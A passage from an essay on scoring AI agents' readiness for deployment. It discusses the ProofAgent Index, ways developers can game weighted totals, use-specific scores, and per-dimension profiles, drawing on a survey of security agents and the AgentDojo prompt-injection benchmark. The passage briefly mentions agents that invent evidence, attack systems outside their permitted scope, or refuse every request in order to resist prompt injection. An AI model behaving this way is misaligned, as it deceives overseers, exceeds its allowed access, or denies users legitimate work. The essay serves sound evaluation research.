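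The formulas show where developers might be tempted to push up a total score. In Bousetouane's tests, for example, the healthcare agent with the weak model scored only 52.04 for Evaluation but had a total of 80.00, because its other three scores were 92 or 93. Its developers could try to raise that total in several ways.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| 5 more points for Evaluation | 81.9 |
| 5 more points for Compliance | 81.1 |
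| Full marks for Context, Compliance and Governance | 84.9 |
| Full marks for those three, and 53 for Evaluation | 85.3 |

The index uses a geometric mean, so a point gained on the weakest dimension counts for more. The handbook notes that this gives countries more incentive to improve their worst results, but that a strong dimension can still make up for a weak one. Here, five points for Evaluation are worth only about 1.75 times as much as five points for Compliance. Assembling compliance evidence is therefore the cheaper way to raise the score if it costs less than about 57% as much as making the agent behave better.

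The last row of the table is more worrying. The threshold for "ready" is 85, so an agent with an Evaluation score of 53 could pass unless it triggered a hard block. Such an agent makes an error on nearly half of the turns in which the testers set a trap. The healthcare agent did about as badly and triggered no block.

Publishing the formula lets critics check whether the builder chose weights to favour a product, but it also lets developers work out which improvement would raise their score with the least effort. A scheme can limit this while still publishing the weights by keeping the test cases private and replacing them regularly. The ProofAgent Index withholds a passing score when evidence is missing, which removes the reward for leaving out a bad result. A minimum score for Evaluation would block the route shown in the table.

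These measures make gaming the score harder but don't remove the motive. This objection is the hardest to answer of those so far, especially for dimensions scored from documents, because a company can write a document without changing the system it describes.

### Ready for what?

Whether a system is ready also depends on what it will do. Some errors are acceptable in an agent that drafts replies for a person to check but not in one that approves loans.

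ProofAgent addresses this objection better than the other schemes in the table. Before a test, the user fills in a profile of the agent. Bousetouane's example is a credit agent that handles personal data in the European Union and takes actions with serious consequences without human oversight. The software uses the profile to interpret the results, so the credit agent has to meet stricter conditions than a low-risk assistant for a company's own staff. The report also records the agent's version and instructions, and Bousetouane presents the score as valid only for the tested use.

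A single score works inside a company, where readers can open the whole report. It works less well in a sales presentation or a public ranking. A buyer who sees "87, ready" may not know that the developer tested the agent without access to customers' accounts. Public grades for models can't avoid this problem, because the grader doesn't know which product the model will go into.

I think the objection defeats any claim that a system is ready in general, but it doesn't apply to a score given for a specific use, version and set of permissions, as long as nobody quotes the number without those details.

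### Profiles beside the total

Critics of single numbers often propose a profile, which shows the result for each dimension separately. The handbook recommends breaking a composite down in this way and uses an index of countries' technological achievement as an example. In the figures selected here, 100 is the best result of any country and 0 is the worst.

| | Finland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **74** | **70** |
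| Patents | 19 | 100 |
| Internet | 86 | 21 |
| Technology exports | 63 | 100 |
| University | 100 | 36 |

Finland and Japan have similar totals but nearly opposite profiles. A minister who saw only the totals would not know that Finland's weak point was patents and Japan's was the internet. An audit team has the same problem if two agents both score 70 but one leaks private data and the other invents facts.

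Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, make the case for profiles in a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers. The survey covers agents that do security work, such as finding flaws, testing defences and repairing code. It calls for researchers to report at least four dimensions instead of a single score:

- **Task effectiveness:** whether the agent achieves the intended security result
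- **Trajectory quality:** how it reasons, uses tools and revises its plans on the way
- **Safety and reliability:** whether it stays within its limits and withstands attacks
- **Cost and reproducibility:** whether others can afford to run it and get the same result

A good final result can come from bad behaviour. An agent may find a real flaw after inventing evidence, attacking a system outside its permitted scope or running up a huge bill. An agent can also fail the task but correctly map the places where an attacker could get in.

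Most of the papers don't measure enough to fill in such a profile. Nie and colleagues found that 51 reported whether the agent succeeded or finished its task, but only one measured whether it chose the right tool. Six tested resistance to prompt injection, five checked whether the agent stayed within its scope, and 70 had no safety measure. An average of the available measurements would hide the missing safety data, whereas a profile would show an empty row under safety.

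A profile can also reveal a defence that works by making the agent useless. An agent that refuses every request will resist every prompt injection. Nie and colleagues point to AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, which checks both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. An agent that scores 0 for usefulness and 100 for security averages 50, the same as an agent that scores 50 on both.

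The recommendation is well argued, but it concerns how researchers should report their tests, and the survey doesn't compare release decisions based on profiles with those based on totals. Profiles also have drawbacks. If two versions of an agent each do better on two of the four dimensions, the profiles don't show which is better overall, so somebody still has to choose. A team could then give the most weight to a dimension on which the version it already wanted to release does better, which is the problem that supporters of a formula want to solve.

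A company can use both separate scores and a single total, for different purposes. Before testing begins, it could set a minimum score for every dimension, then hold back any version that misses a minimum or lacks a result. It could use a total with published weights to track progress or choose a candidate among the remaining versions. If other reasonable weights would change the order of the leading versions, named people could make the choice instead. The hypothetical agent that scored 20 for resistance to prompt injection would be held back at the first step, regardless of its average.
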